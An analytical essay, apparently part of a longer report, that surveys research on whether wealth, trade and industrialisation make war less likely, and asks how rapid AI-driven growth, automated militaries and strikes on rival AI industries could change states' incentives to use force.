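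Putin's public case for the war concerned history and security more than profit. In a July 2021 essay he claimed that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and before the invasion his government demanded that NATO stop expanding. Such aims can outweigh an economic loss. In the earlier example, a state that could extract only a fifth of the target's value fell short by 13. With a 70% chance of winning, it would still attack if it valued the non-economic results of victory at more than about 19.

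Russia also seems to have misjudged the war. Its troops tried to take Kyiv in the first days and withdrew from the area within six weeks. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. The siege of Mariupol wrecked the Azovstal steelworks, one of the largest in Europe, which a conqueror seeking profit would have wanted intact. A government that expected a quick victory would have assumed higher p and s, and lower C and L, than it got, so it could have expected the invasion to pay even on economic grounds.

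An economic motive for conquest is harder to rule out for Russia than for most rich countries, because Russia depends heavily on oil and gas. In a study summarised by the website PoliSciData, states that rely on income from land were more likely to compete for territory, whether they were democracies or autocracies. The results, from 160 regression models, suggest that some governments still have economic reasons for conquest, though most no longer do.

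Attributing the invasion to nostalgia or error is risky, because if scholars explained away every attempted conquest like this, no war could ever count against the theory. A fairer test is whether Russia ends up richer than it would have been at peace. Revenue from the captured land would have to exceed the cost of the war, the sanctions and the investment that Russia gave up. The early losses make that unlikely, but the revenue could continue for decades, so the final result is not yet known.

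## Does economic growth make war less likely?

Economic growth should in theory make war rarer, because a state that can earn a high return at home gives up more when it spends its resources on conquest. The idea that growth brings peace combines three claims: that rich states fight less than poor ones, that fast-growing states fight less than stagnant ones, and that states fight less with their trading partners. A country can be rich and grow slowly, like Japan, or be poor and grow quickly, like Ethiopia. The evidence that rich states fight less is fairly good, though it applies mainly to wars over territory. The evidence on trade is mixed, and studies of growth rates mostly find that fast growth makes violence more likely.

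Most researchers in this field count militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These disputes range from a warship sent too close to a coast to a world war, so some researchers count only those in which somebody died. Researchers usually compare pairs of countries year by year, so France and Germany in 1975 would be one observation. They then estimate how the chance of a dispute varies with the pair's income, trade or politics, holding other differences constant.

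### Do rich states fight less?

Democracies rarely go to war with one another, and many political scientists credit democracy itself. *The Capitalist Peace* (Gartzke, 2007) argues instead that democracies stay at peace because most of them are also rich, have open markets and want similar things from world politics.

He tested this on pairs of states from 1950 to 1992. He measured development by income per person in the poorer state of each pair, and markets by an index, drawn from International Monetary Fund reports, of how freely money could cross a country's borders. He measured shared interests by how similarly the two states voted in the United Nations General Assembly. Pairs with open markets and similar votes had fewer disputes, and democracy no longer had a statistically significant effect once he included all these measures. Development reduced disputes between neighbours but increased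 them between states that did not share a border, because wealth pays for the ships and aircraft needed to fight far from home.

Allan Dafoe disputed the result on democracy in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011). He found that it depended on missing data, which excluded some communist countries and the years before 1966, and on how Gartzke controlled for region and the passage of time. Markets and wealth may therefore add to the effect of democracy without replacing it.

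Gartzke's sample mixed rich and poor countries. *Democratic vs. Capitalist Peace* (Ekmekci 2014) left out pairs of two developed countries and studied the rest from 1951 to 2000. The poorer state in a pair had an average income of $3,000 per person. Raising the poorer state's income by one standard deviation, or $3,150, cut the chance of a dispute by almost 20%. Democracy had no significant effect. The estimated chance of a dispute was almost 7% if the poorer state had an income of $1,000 per person and below 2% if it had $20,000. Few developing countries were close to that rich, so the lower estimate is partly extrapolation. The presence of a major power raised the chance of a dispute by about a third.

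Economic growth may make war less likely only after a country reaches a middle level of income. In *Violent Adolescence*, Boehmer and Sobek (2005) found that states at an intermediate level of development were the most prone to disputes. The poorest states lack the means to press territorial claims, while the richest have less reason to because they depend more on services and commerce than on natural resources. If this pattern holds, a poor country that grows richer becomes more dangerous before it becomes safer. China's income per person is still a fraction of America's, so it may not yet be rich enough for further growth to make it safer.

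### Wealth changes what states fight over

Gartzke's finding about distant countries suggests that wealth affects what kind of wars a state fights as well as how many. *To conquer or compel*, by Gartzke and Rohner, models this formally. In the model, development makes a state less willing to fight for land and other tangible assets, but better able to project power. Rich states therefore fight less often to conquer territory and more often to impose their preferred policies on others or to police shared spaces such as the sea.

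Suppose a poor state starts four disputes over territory and one over another government's policies in a century. After it becomes rich, it starts one over territory and four over policies. A researcher who counted disputes without separating them by cause would conclude that wealth had no effect. Gartzke and Rohner think offsetting changes like these help explain why earlier studies found so little evidence of a link between development and war.

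American uses of force fit the pattern fairly well. The United States bombed Serbia in 1999 to end the Serbian campaign in Kosovo and struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 to set back a technology it feared, but it annexed no territory in either case.

An attack on a rival's data centres would be much more like the strikes on Iran than like an invasion. Evidence that rich countries have given up conquest is therefore weak evidence that they would not use force over AI.

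### The investment-war trade-off

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1919 that industry would gradually make war obsolete. Chatagnier and Castelli (2016), in *A Modern Peace?*, turned his argument into a testable theory. In a farming society, rulers grow richer by acquiring land and the people who work it. In an industrial society, growth comes from improving existing resources, and firms have to keep reinvesting their profits in innovation. War slows this growth by using money that the country could have invested, which also leaves the government with less tax revenue.

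Industrialisation also shifts political power from the old military and landowning elite to factory owners and workers, who have little interest in empire. Schumpeter thought attitudes would change more slowly than the economy, so an industrial country could still go to war because of habits left over from an earlier age.

Unlike Gartzke's theory, this one does not depend on whether private investors or the state own the factories. A communist country with a large industrial sector should become more peaceful, just as a capitalist one should.

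The theory has no equations. To test it, Chatagnier and Castelli measured industrialisation as industry's share of a country's economic output, using World Bank figures. They studied individual countries from 1960 to 2007 and pairs of countries from 1960 to 2002, and counted only new disputes in which at least one person died. Their models controlled for democracy, military strength, trade, nuclear weapons and several measures of capitalism.

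In most models of individual countries, a country with no industry had roughly a 10% to 15% chance of entering a fatal dispute in a given year. The chance fell to between 0.5% and 1.5% at very high levels of industrialisation, and most of the decline came in the early stages. The baseline estimate implies that moving ten percentage points of output from agriculture to industry cuts the odds of a fatal dispute by about a quarter. For pairs of countries, the same change in the more industrialised state cuts the odds by about 40%, though these estimates are less certain because fatal disputes between any two particular countries are rare.

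In three of the four models of country pairs, fatal disputes were significantly less common when both states were more democratic. The exception was the model that included Gartzke's index of open capital markets. That fits his claim about democracy, but the index was available for fewer than half of the observations, and the smaller sample could also have hidden a real effect of democracy.

Chatagnier and Castelli chose industry's share of output to separate manufacturing countries from rich exporters of raw materials. But the World Bank's definition of industry includes mining and oil extraction, so Saudi Arabia appears more industrialised than Germany. It is also unclear whether industrialising matters more than simply moving out of farming. In the models of individual countries, a shift from agriculture to services reduced fatal disputes about as much as a shift to industry did, but in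 the models of pairs of countries, the shift to services had no clear effect. This uncertainty matters for the United States, which earns most of its income from services.

The researchers also did not measure how much a country could earn by investing instead of fighting, which is the trade-off that gives the theory its name. They call the study a first exploration and acknowledge that industrial countries also trade more and educate more of their people, either of which could explain some of the peace.

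### Which wars would a higher cost prevent?

Suppose the theory is right and industrialisation makes war more costly. Fearon's model suggests that this would prevent some wars more easily than others.

In the earlier example of bluffing, state A did not know whether war would cost its rival 0.1 or 0.4 of the prize. Its best option was to demand 0.9, which carried a 50% risk of war. If war costs every state an extra 0.1, A can demand 0.7 without risking war. Demanding the whole prize would give A an even chance of getting it or fighting a war worth 0.3 to A, an average of 0.65. A therefore does better to demand 0.7, which eliminates the risk of war.

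Raising the cost of war does less to stop a preventive attack than it does to stop the gamble, which a modest rise was enough to prevent. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning was about to rise from 50% to 80%, and B attacked when war cost it 0.1 per period. That cost would have to quadruple, to 0.4, before B would no longer attack.

### Do fast-growing states fight less?

A country that is growing quickly has reason to wait, since it will be stronger in ten years. But growth also changes the balance of power. If one economy grows by 8% a year and another by 2%, the first can grow from half the second's size to match it in about twelve years. The slower-growing state may then have a motive for preventive war, even though both countries are getting richer.

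*Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict* (Boehmer, 2010) studied states around the world from 1875 to 1999 and found that economic growth raised the risk of violent conflict, while growth in military spending did not. Economic slowdowns did not lead to violent conflict either. Boehmer argues that several years of good growth make leaders more willing to answer a threat with force and to escalate.

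Boehmer and Sacko (2023), in *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War*, reached a similar result for individual states and for pairs of states. They emphasize that after a long expansion, both leaders and the public are too optimistic about what force can achieve. In Fearon's terms, growth can widen the disagreement over who would win. They also found that trade and democracy, including democracy elsewhere in the region, made war less likely.

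These results are consistent with the finding that rich states fight less over territory. Growth may raise the risk of war while it is happening, even if the resulting wealth later lowers that risk.

### Peaking powers

The political scientist Michael Beckley (2023) thinks the danger comes when fast growth ends. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, he argues that a long boom gives a country the means to challenge the international order, and a long slowdown then gives it the motive. By then its citizens expect rising incomes, and its rivals are alarmed and see an opportunity. Its government may conclude that it has only a few years to act.

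Beckley examined every great power since about 1870 that grew quickly and then slowed for a long time. He wrote in *The Dangers of Peak China* (2023), a summary of the study, that none of them became less ambitious. Most suppressed dissent at home and expanded abroad, but in very different ways.

| Power | Slowdown | Response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Depressions from the 1880s | High tariffs, a large navy, territory in Latin America and East Asia |
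| Russia | End of its boom around 1900 | Military occupation of parts of Korea and Manchuria |
| Germany and Japan | Crises between the world wars | Conquest of neighbouring countries |
| Japan | End of its postwar boom in the 1970s | Trade, investment and diplomacy |
| Russia | Lower commodity prices after 2008 | Pressure on former Soviet states, then the annexation of Crimea |
| China | Growth more than halved in the 2010s | Overseas loans, more warships, military bases in the South China Sea |

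Beckley's finding is compatible with Boehmer's result on slowdowns. Boehmer studied all kinds of states and asked whether people died in a conflict, while Beckley studied a few great powers and counted tariffs and foreign loans as expansion, as well as invasions. A slowdown could make great powers more assertive without usually making them fight.

But the cases cannot show that peaking powers are more dangerous than rising ones without a comparison with countries that kept growing, and Boehmer's evidence indicates that those countries are more violent. The slowdowns also differ in severity. Germany fell into a depression after 1929, while China's growth rate has declined but still ranks in the top tenth of countries, as the economist Branko Milanovic points out in *How severe is China's growth slowdown (in historical perspective)?* He considers a slowdown normal for a country that has grown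 richer and caught up with the technological frontier in many fields.

Beckley concluded from this pattern, in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, that a slowing China was a weaker rival in the long run but "a more explosive near-term threat". A 2022 review in Responsible Statecraft of a book Beckley co-wrote welcomed the book's attention to China's slowdown, but questioned its use of Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 to predict what China will do.

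By April 2026, Beckley saw a new era of competition among stagnating powers, with advantages as well as dangers (Tufts Now, 2026). The bargaining model implies one advantage, which is that when no great power is growing quickly, the balance between them shifts slowly and they have less reason for preventive war. This would change if AI made one country grow rapidly before its rivals did.

### Do trading partners fight less?

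Beckley thinks Japan responded so differently to its two slowdowns because it faced trade barriers in the 1930s but could sell its goods abroad in the 1970s. His explanation depends on the older idea that countries fight less when they can get what they need by trading.

Some statistical evidence supports this. In *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace*, Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal (2003) studied fatal disputes from 1885 to 1992 and found that trade substantially reduced them when it was important to the two countries' economies. Unlike Gartzke's study, theirs covers the decades before the First World War. The sociologist Weede argues that free trade also works indirectly, by bringing prosperity, which supports democracy and peace. But in Chatagnier and Castelli's models of individual countries, those that traded more were, if anything, slightly more likely to enter a fatal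 dispute.

War interrupts trade, so countries that trade more have more to lose by fighting. But a rival can take advantage of this by demanding more, since a country with more to lose has a reason to give way. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, in *Investing in the Peace*, therefore proposed that economic ties also prevent war by helping governments judge whether a rival's threats are serious. When a government threatens war, investors move their money elsewhere. A government that was bluffing would be reluctant to accept that loss, so a rival has more reason to believe one that persists. Dafoe and Kelsey (2014), in *Observing the capitalist peace*, note that countries with open capital markets do tend to have fewer disputes and wars. Still, such signals do not solve commitment problems.

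The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) that leaders care less about current trade than about the trade they expect in future. A country that depends on imports gains while trade continues, but suffers badly if a supplier cuts it off, because it has built its economy around goods it can no longer get. Dependence therefore makes war less likely when leaders expect trade to continue, but more likely when they expect to lose it.

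In a simplified version, a country gains G if trade continues, which has probability q, and loses D if it stops. Peace is then worth

qG − (1 − q)D.

Suppose that war would be worth −5 to the country. The numbers below are invented.

| Country | Gain (G) | Loss (D) | Chance that trade continues (q) | Value of peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on trade | 10 | 15 | 90% | 7.5 | Peace |
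| Dependent on trade | 10 | 15 | 30% | −7.5 | War |
| Nearly self-sufficient | 2 | 3 | 30% | −1.5 | Peace |

The dependent country chooses war if it believes the chance of continued trade is below 40%. The nearly self-sufficient country would not fight over trade even if it were certain to lose all its trade.

Japan in 1941 is the clearest example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's navy had perhaps two years of reserves. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

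Dependence alone does not explain why the two governments failed to reach a deal. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) make a similar objection to several accounts of why Germany and Japan attacked stronger opponents. They argue that weakness harms a state's prospects in war as well as in peace, so it is not obvious why weakness should lead to war. A commitment problem could explain the failure to reach a deal. If Japan had given up its conquests in return for oil, the United States could have stopped the oil again and demanded more.

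Copeland's argument implies that today's export controls carry a risk of war that current trade figures do not show. Each time Washington tightens its rules on chip exports or Beijing suspends exports of a mineral, the other side has more reason to expect the supply to end. The risk should fall as each country develops its own supplies, because a cutoff cannot hurt a country that no longer depends on the imports.

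### The dispute over 1914

The First World War is the standard objection to all of these theories. Europe had gone from 1871 to 1914 without a war between its great powers, and its economies were industrialising quickly. As Weede acknowledges, trade and foreign investment were already fairly global, and migrants faced few political barriers. Britain was Germany's largest export market, yet the two countries still went to war.

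Copeland replies that Germany's dependence on trade added to its reasons for war because its leaders expected to lose access to markets and supplies. Germany needed imported food and raw materials, but France, Russia and the United States had raised their tariffs, and British politicians were debating whether to favour trade within the empire.

Chatagnier and Castelli blame nationalist ideologies left over from a pre-industrial past. That is possible, but their data start in 1960, so they cannot use them to test it. The explanation also has the same weakness as attributing Russia's invasion of Ukraine to nostalgia.

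Trade may also have made deterrence harder before 1914. It raised the value of European labour, which made soldiers more expensive and limited how far governments could enlarge the armies that were supposed to discourage an attack.

The simplest explanation is that trade gave German leaders more to lose from war, but not enough to outweigh their fear of a stronger Russia. If so, trade could have made war less likely in other years and still failed to prevent it in 1914.

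The comparison with China is imperfect because Chinese manufacturers rely far more on foreign investment and on production chains that run through many countries than German manufacturers did in 1914. War would therefore disrupt production inside China as well as its exports. But the United States and China are trying to reduce their dependence on each other in the industries that matter most for AI.

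### Does wealth cause the peace?

Peace also makes countries richer. *War! What is it Good For?*, a study of 1960 to 2000, estimated that 10% more conflict, weighted by deaths, lowered a country's income per person in 2000 by 1.2% to 1.6%. De Groot, Bozzoli and colleagues found in *The global economic burden of violent conflict* that the world's losses last long after the fighting ends.

The damage from war probably explains only part of why richer states have fewer disputes. At that rate, a fifth less conflict would make a country about 2% to 3% richer, whereas in Ekmekci's study, a fifth fewer disputes went with an income twice as high. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure conflict differently. A common cause is harder to rule out. Competent government and secure borders, for instance, could make a country both rich and peaceful.

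Another difficulty is that even a study with hundreds of thousands of observations has very few that concern a possible war between great powers. Most concern countries that would never have fought each other anyway. American and Chinese troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969. China was very poor both times, which fits the idea that wealth brings peace, but two cases are far too few to establish it.

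The great powers acquired nuclear weapons in the same decades in which they became rich. Fear of nuclear retaliation can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, and perhaps Soviet industrialisation can too. Trade and shared interests cannot, because the two countries traded little and had opposed political systems. Chatagnier and Castelli rightly point out that nuclear weapons cannot explain peace between countries that do not have them. They also found that nuclear powers entered more fatal disputes than other states, but this does not show that the weapons fail to deter, since those disputes may have been with much weaker opponents.

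The evidence supports the claim that rich countries with modern economies seldom fight their neighbours for land, plausibly in part because they would lose the returns from peaceful investment. It does not support the broader claim that growth in general prevents war, because rapid and uneven growth seems to increase the danger. The United States and China are not neighbours, and neither would need the other's land to get ahead in AI, so the strongest evidence that wealth promotes peace is least relevant to the kind of force they would be most likely to use over AI.

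## How might advanced AI change the returns to force?

Most of the evidence on growth and war comes from economies that grew by a few percent a year. Some researchers expect advanced AI to make economies grow far faster, which would affect every term in the earlier inequality for when an attacker gains from using force, p·s·V − L > (1 + r)C. The left side is what the attacker expects to extract from a target, minus the losses from sanctions and reduced trade. The right side is what the resources spent on the attack would have been worth if invested at home.

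Nobody knows how fast growth would be. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and most economists do not expect a large acceleration.

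### Faster growth cuts both ways

Suppose a war stops a country's growth for two years. At a growth rate of 3%, the country misses a 6% increase in output. At 30%, it misses a 69% increase. Faster growth raises the inequality's r, the return on resources kept at home. In the earlier example, a state that could extract half of its target's value was better off staying at peace if it could earn more than 50% at home. Two years of investment at 30% would earn 69%.

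But a country also loses more by falling behind when growth is fast. If two countries follow the same growth path and one is a year ahead, the leader's economy is 3% larger when growth is 3% a year and 30% larger when growth is 30% a year.

The table combines the two effects. Two countries each start with an output of 100. One attacks the other, stopping the victim's growth for two years and its own for one.

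| Growth rate | Attacker's output after two years of peace | Attacker's output after the attack | Attacker's size relative to its rival after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 106 | 103 | 1.03 times |
| 30% | 169 | 130 | 1.3 times |
| 100% | 400 | 200 | 2 times |

At 3% growth, the attacker gives up about 3% of its output to become 3% larger than its rival. If output doubles every year, the attacker gives up half its output to become twice as large as its rival. Whether the exchange is attractive depends on how much its government cares about relative size.

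Let w be the weight that the government puts on a percentage gain in relative size, compared with the same percentage gain in its own output. Let F be the other costs of the attack, such as lives, and g the growth rate. In this example the attack is worthwhile if

(w − 1) × ln(1 + g) > F,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A government that cares more about its own output (w below 1) will not attack at any growth rate, and faster growth gives it more reason not to. If w is 2 and F is 0.2, the left side is 0.03 at 3% growth and 0.26 at 30%, so the government attacks only when growth is fast. Faster growth therefore makes governments that mainly want wealth more peaceful and governments that mainly fear domination more dangerous.

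An economy can keep growing during a war. *The Economics of War* (2026) models two countries with stylised features of the United States and Iran. In the model, the advanced economy keeps growing under heavy militarisation as long as the destruction is limited, though it grows much less than it would in peace. A great power that attacks a much weaker country may therefore lose less than the example assumes, but a war between the United States and China would probably destroy more.

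A rising state can also choose to grow more slowly to avoid a war. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) models a rising state that first decides whether to remove barriers that hold back its economy, and then offers the declining state a share of the gains. In some cases it keeps the barriers for at least the first period, and both sides stay at peace but are poorer than they could have been. The model is about trade barriers, but a state leading in AI could face the same choice over how fast to build data centres. Its rivals would need a way to check that it was holding back.

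### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The research organisation Forethought has examined whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone.

Suppose country A's economy is 50% larger than country B's, and both grow at 3% a year. A will still be 50% larger in a century, because exponential growth (growth at a constant rate) keeps the ratio between two economies fixed when their rates are equal. B is about 14 years behind, since it needs that long to reach A's current size.

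Now suppose that both economies grow faster as they get larger. B still reaches each stage 14 years after A, but A grows much more in those 14 years than it used to. Once A's output doubles every two years, it doubles seven times in 14 years, so A is 128 times as large as B and produces over 99% of their combined output.

Growth might speed up in this way because AI could remove the limit that the supply of workers places on today's economies. A country can use its output to build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers to run them. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce more output.

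One objection Forethought considers is that if the United States starts with a quarter of world output, the other countries can trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc than it does alone. To outgrow them, a country or alliance must start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks AI could give the United States such a share, and points out that Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the American share would reach about 70%.

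Britain is a weak precedent for a country outgrowing others by peaceful means alone. Its rise took four centuries, and it conquered a large empire along the way.

Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and a leader's output might fall sharply if it stopped trading. Forethought replies that the leader could recover quickly. If output fell by two-thirds, an economy growing at 3% a year would need about 37 years to return to its old level, but one that doubled every year would need less than two. Faster recovery would also make sanctions (part of L in the inequality) a weaker deterrent to an attack.

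A country might also hesitate to join an alliance that planned to leave other countries behind, because a majority of the members could later do the same to the rest of the alliance. Forethought thinks shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear.

The argument excludes military intervention, but the countries being left behind would have a strong motive for preventive war, because they would face a large and lasting loss of power even if the leading country had broken no rule and threatened nobody.

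### How long would a lead last?

Forethought thinks the most serious objection to its argument is that other countries can copy technologies the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would help them by selling AI abroad, because AI is more valuable when combined with foreign factories, workers and raw materials. To stop this, the leader's government would have to ban profitable sales and make the country poorer in exchange for a larger share of world output.

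If other countries copy the leader's technology after T years, and both sides grow at rate g, the leader is about (1 + g)^T times as large as an otherwise identical follower. With 3% growth and a ten-year delay, the leader is 34% larger. With 30% growth and the same delay, it is almost 14 times as large, but if the delay falls to one year, it is only 30% larger. Faster growth widens the gap only if copying does not speed up enough to offset it.

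How quickly followers could copy the leader's technology depends on whether they have good AI of their own. Human engineers might need a year to take apart and copy a machine that the leader's AI had already made obsolete. Followers with AI only slightly worse than the leader's could copy much faster. Spying might also become harder if AI systems replaced the researchers whom foreign agents now recruit. However, Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

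The opposing view is that being first matters less than using AI well. Jackson uses Ding's distinction between a sprint to develop a very advanced AI and a marathon to spread it through the economy. The winner of the sprint receives the benefits over many years, and accidents and misuse reduce them.

In a simple example, one country adopts advanced AI immediately. It gains 10 a year but loses 4 to AI accidents, for a net gain of 6. Its rival starts three years later and manages the risks better, so it loses only 1 a year, for a net gain of 9. After nine years, both have gained 54, and from then on the late starter is ahead.

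On this view, a state that went to war for a short lead would suffer heavy losses for very little gain. Jackson's argument is strongest if the benefits accumulate gradually, as he assumes. It would fail if the leading state could disarm or dominate its rivals before they caught up. Even a lead that would fade within three years could be worth fighting over if the leader needed only one year to disarm or dominate them.

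### What would force rest on in an automated economy?

In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), the independent researcher Carl Shulman described an economy in which machines do almost all the work. A country's strength now depends largely on how many people it has and how productive they are. Shulman thinks that once machines can build more machines without human help, natural resources will limit industry and therefore military power. These resources include energy, metals, places to put solar panels, and the Earth's capacity to give off waste heat.

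He expects such an economy to double within months, partly because of the price of chips. An H100, an advanced AI chip at the time, cost about $30,000 and by his estimate could do roughly as much computation as a human brain. If AI software could use the chip to do work worth $100 an hour, the work would earn enough to buy another chip in 300 hours. He also points out that a solar panel can already generate as much energy in under a year as it takes to make one, and that fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in weeks. He thought it more likely than not that the transition would begin within twenty years.

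The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that complex organisms reproduce much more slowly than simple ones, so an economy that has to make computer chips might need years to double. The objection matters for war because slower growth would give other countries more time to catch up or find allies.

If Shulman is right, automation could remove some of the reasons modern conquest yields poor returns. Brooks argued that a conqueror could not easily exploit a knowledge-based economy because skilled workers might flee or work slowly. Flight, slow work and strikes would matter little to a conqueror whose own machines could do the work, and a captured province would be more like an oilfield than a software industry. V and s could then both rise for territory with plenty of sunlight or minerals.

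Much of what an automated economy would need has no owner yet. Most of the sunlight reaching Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and nobody owns the Moon or the asteroids. In Shulman's example, a robotic industry that doubles twelve times in a year becomes 4,096 times as large. A country with a one-year lead could claim most of the resources in space before anyone else arrived, and its advantage could last after its rivals had acquired the same technology. It could do this without taking anything from another state, but its rivals might use force to stop it.

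Rendall and colleagues suggest that rapid growth could largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. Shulman's account makes this less certain, because food, medicine and manufactured goods might become abundant while states competed harder for the resources that limited further growth.

Shulman also thinks that a large industrial lead would raise p, the chance of success. A country with far more factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile and send swarms of tiny drones to find and sabotage weapons. He suggests that a rival only one or two years behind might be unable to put up a fight. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as a precedent, in which guided weapons helped the American-led coalition inflict hundreds of times as many casualties as it suffered. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is weak evidence of how a great power would fare against a nuclear-armed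 rival.

### Machines that fight and occupy

According to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, the Russian military hopes that unmanned systems will take over many combat and support roles, which would reduce its losses and its need for manpower. Russia's technology still lags behind that of the United States, Israel and China.

Cheaper fighting narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. In the earlier game over $100, fighting cost each player $20, and both preferred any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31 to fighting. If fighting cost each player only $5, that range would shrink to splits between $46/$54 and $54/$46. They could still make a deal, but a small misjudgement would be more likely to prevent one.

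Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that automation will make conflicts more frequent but less decisive. Governments will use force more readily if few of their own people are at risk. But losses in war also show how much each side is willing to suffer, which helps them agree on terms. A battle between machines shows whose machines are better but reveals little about what either side would sacrifice. The fighting may therefore drag on until one side finds a way to inflict harm that matters more. Gartzke fears this will often mean attacking civilians.

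*The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) mentions supporting evidence from Pakistan, where militants under American drone attack tended to carry out more attacks on civilians. These groups were weak and could not strike back at the aircraft or their operators. Two great powers, however, could destroy each other's valuable equipment and infrastructure, so a war between their machines would reveal more about what each was willing to lose.

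Unmanned systems can also limit escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, uses game theory to study a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It identifies three ways autonomous weapons could make war more likely: by improving an attacker's chance of success (p), reducing the economic cost of war (C), or increasing the political benefits of fighting, which the inequality leaves out. None of these effects is certain, but each would give America's competitors slightly more reason to attack the third country.

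The dissertation recommends that the United States develop technology that improves its chance of winning and lowers the cost of mobilising its forces, rather than technology that makes fighting cheaper. If the United States could send forces quickly and cheaply, an attacker would have more reason to expect it to defend the country being attacked. The same technology can encourage or deter an attack, depending on who has it.

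In a test using a hypothetical scenario, robotic weapons did not significantly change Russian public support for a military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. This is evidence against the idea that people support wars more readily when machines do the fighting, though it comes from only one scenario in one country. Governments that do not need public approval might still find it easier to send machines than soldiers.

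Occupying territory is harder for machines than destroying targets. Drones have destroyed thousands of vehicles and buildings in Ukraine, but no army has used them to govern a city. An occupier has to search homes, tell rebels from bystanders and keep services running. AI could help with surveillance, and Gartzke expects automation to strengthen ground forces more than other parts of the military. If AI made occupation much cheaper, it would remove one of the main reasons rich countries avoid conquest.

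A robot that patrols a street could be working in a factory instead, so Coe and Markowitz's point about soldiers also applies to robots. If robots became ten times as productive in factories and an occupier needed only a tenth as many of them, the occupier would still give up just as much output.

### Better prediction is not the same as military power

Shulman's reasoning suggests that more AI and industry will produce more military power. Lindsay doubts the relationship is so simple. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to win decisively.

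He draws on earlier work with Avi Goldfarb on what happens when machines make prediction easy. A machine might estimate where an enemy unit is or which engine will fail next, but its prediction is useful only with good data and judgement about what to do. As prediction becomes easier, data and judgement become more valuable, so people become more important in war. Conditions are also less stable in war than in business, where contracts and courts keep them fairly stable, because the enemy hides, lies and attacks the sources of data.

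Even if an AI system can predict with 95% accuracy whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, a commander must still judge whether destroying it is worth the risk of a wider war. Armies also tend to respond to deadlier weapons by spreading out, which makes their operations harder to coordinate. Lindsay expects AI to worsen these coordination problems, and points to Ukraine, where both sides have used drones in a long war of attrition.

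The argument applies best to AI that makes predictions for human commanders. It would be weaker for advanced AI that could also plan operations and coordinate units. Lindsay argues that some judgements, such as what is worth killing and dying for, will remain beyond AI, but a government could decide that itself and leave most of the fighting to machines.

Even if AI makes an army stronger, the effect on the risk of war is unclear. If everyone can see that one side has become stronger, the other has reason to make concessions instead of fighting. But many military uses of AI depend on secrecy and surprise, so the stronger side may be unable to prove its strength, as Japan was in 1904. AI can also give states more to fight over. Lindsay notes that Taiwan's leading chipmaker, TSMC, might make the island more important to the United States.

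### Why denial may pay more than seizure

Advanced AI may increase the returns to denying a rival its AI more than the returns to seizing anything. A state that only wants to set its rival back does not have to extract value from what it attacks, so s drops out of the inequality. Denial pays if

p·D − L > (1 + r)C,

where D is the value to the attacker of the rival's setback.

Suppose a rival's AI industry is worth 100, and the attacker could earn a 30% return by investing at home. An invasion to seize the industry would cost 20 and have a 70% chance of success, but fighting and sabotage would leave only a tenth of the value to extract. After losing 5 in trade, the attacker would get back 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 2 on average, compared with 26 from investing the 20 at home. A strike to destroy the industry might cost 5 and be worth 40 to the attacker if it succeeded. With the same chance of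 success and the same loss of trade, the strike would return 0.7 × 40 − 5 = 23 on average, compared with 6.5 from investing the 5 at home.

Faster growth increases D because each year of delay leaves the rival further behind. AI could also lower C by making destruction cheaper. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that an AI system matters strategically if it lets one side destroy the other's forces for a fraction of what it costs to protect or replace them. By this standard, a small model that helps cheap drones find their targets can matter more than a much larger general-purpose model. The argument concerns military forces, but the same cost comparison applies to data centres and power stations. AI could also make defence cheaper, for example by guiding interceptors, which might remove the attacker's advantage.

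Fast growth makes each year of a rival's setback more valuable to the attacker, but it can also shorten the setback. At 30% annual growth, delaying a rival by a year makes the attacker 30% larger relative to it. If the rival can rebuild in two months, the attacker gains less than 5% and might have to strike repeatedly. And if Jackson is right that a lead in AI is worth little, an attacker also gains little by preventing a rival from getting one.

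Retaliation could also make denial unprofitable. In the example, a strike that led to 20 in additional damage at home would earn the attacker only 3, less than staying at peace would.

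## Which parts of an AI industry can be seized, and which only destroyed?

Some parts of an AI industry would survive capture much better than others, which matters to a state that wants a rival's AI for itself. The replacement times in the table are rough estimates for an owner who can still buy equipment abroad.

| Input | Can an attacker capture it in working order? | Can an attacker copy it? | Can an attacker destroy it? | Time to replace |
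|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Yes, but it would probably soon stop | Only over many years | Easily | Three years or more |
| Chips | Yes | Only with an advanced factory | Easily | Months, if someone will sell them |
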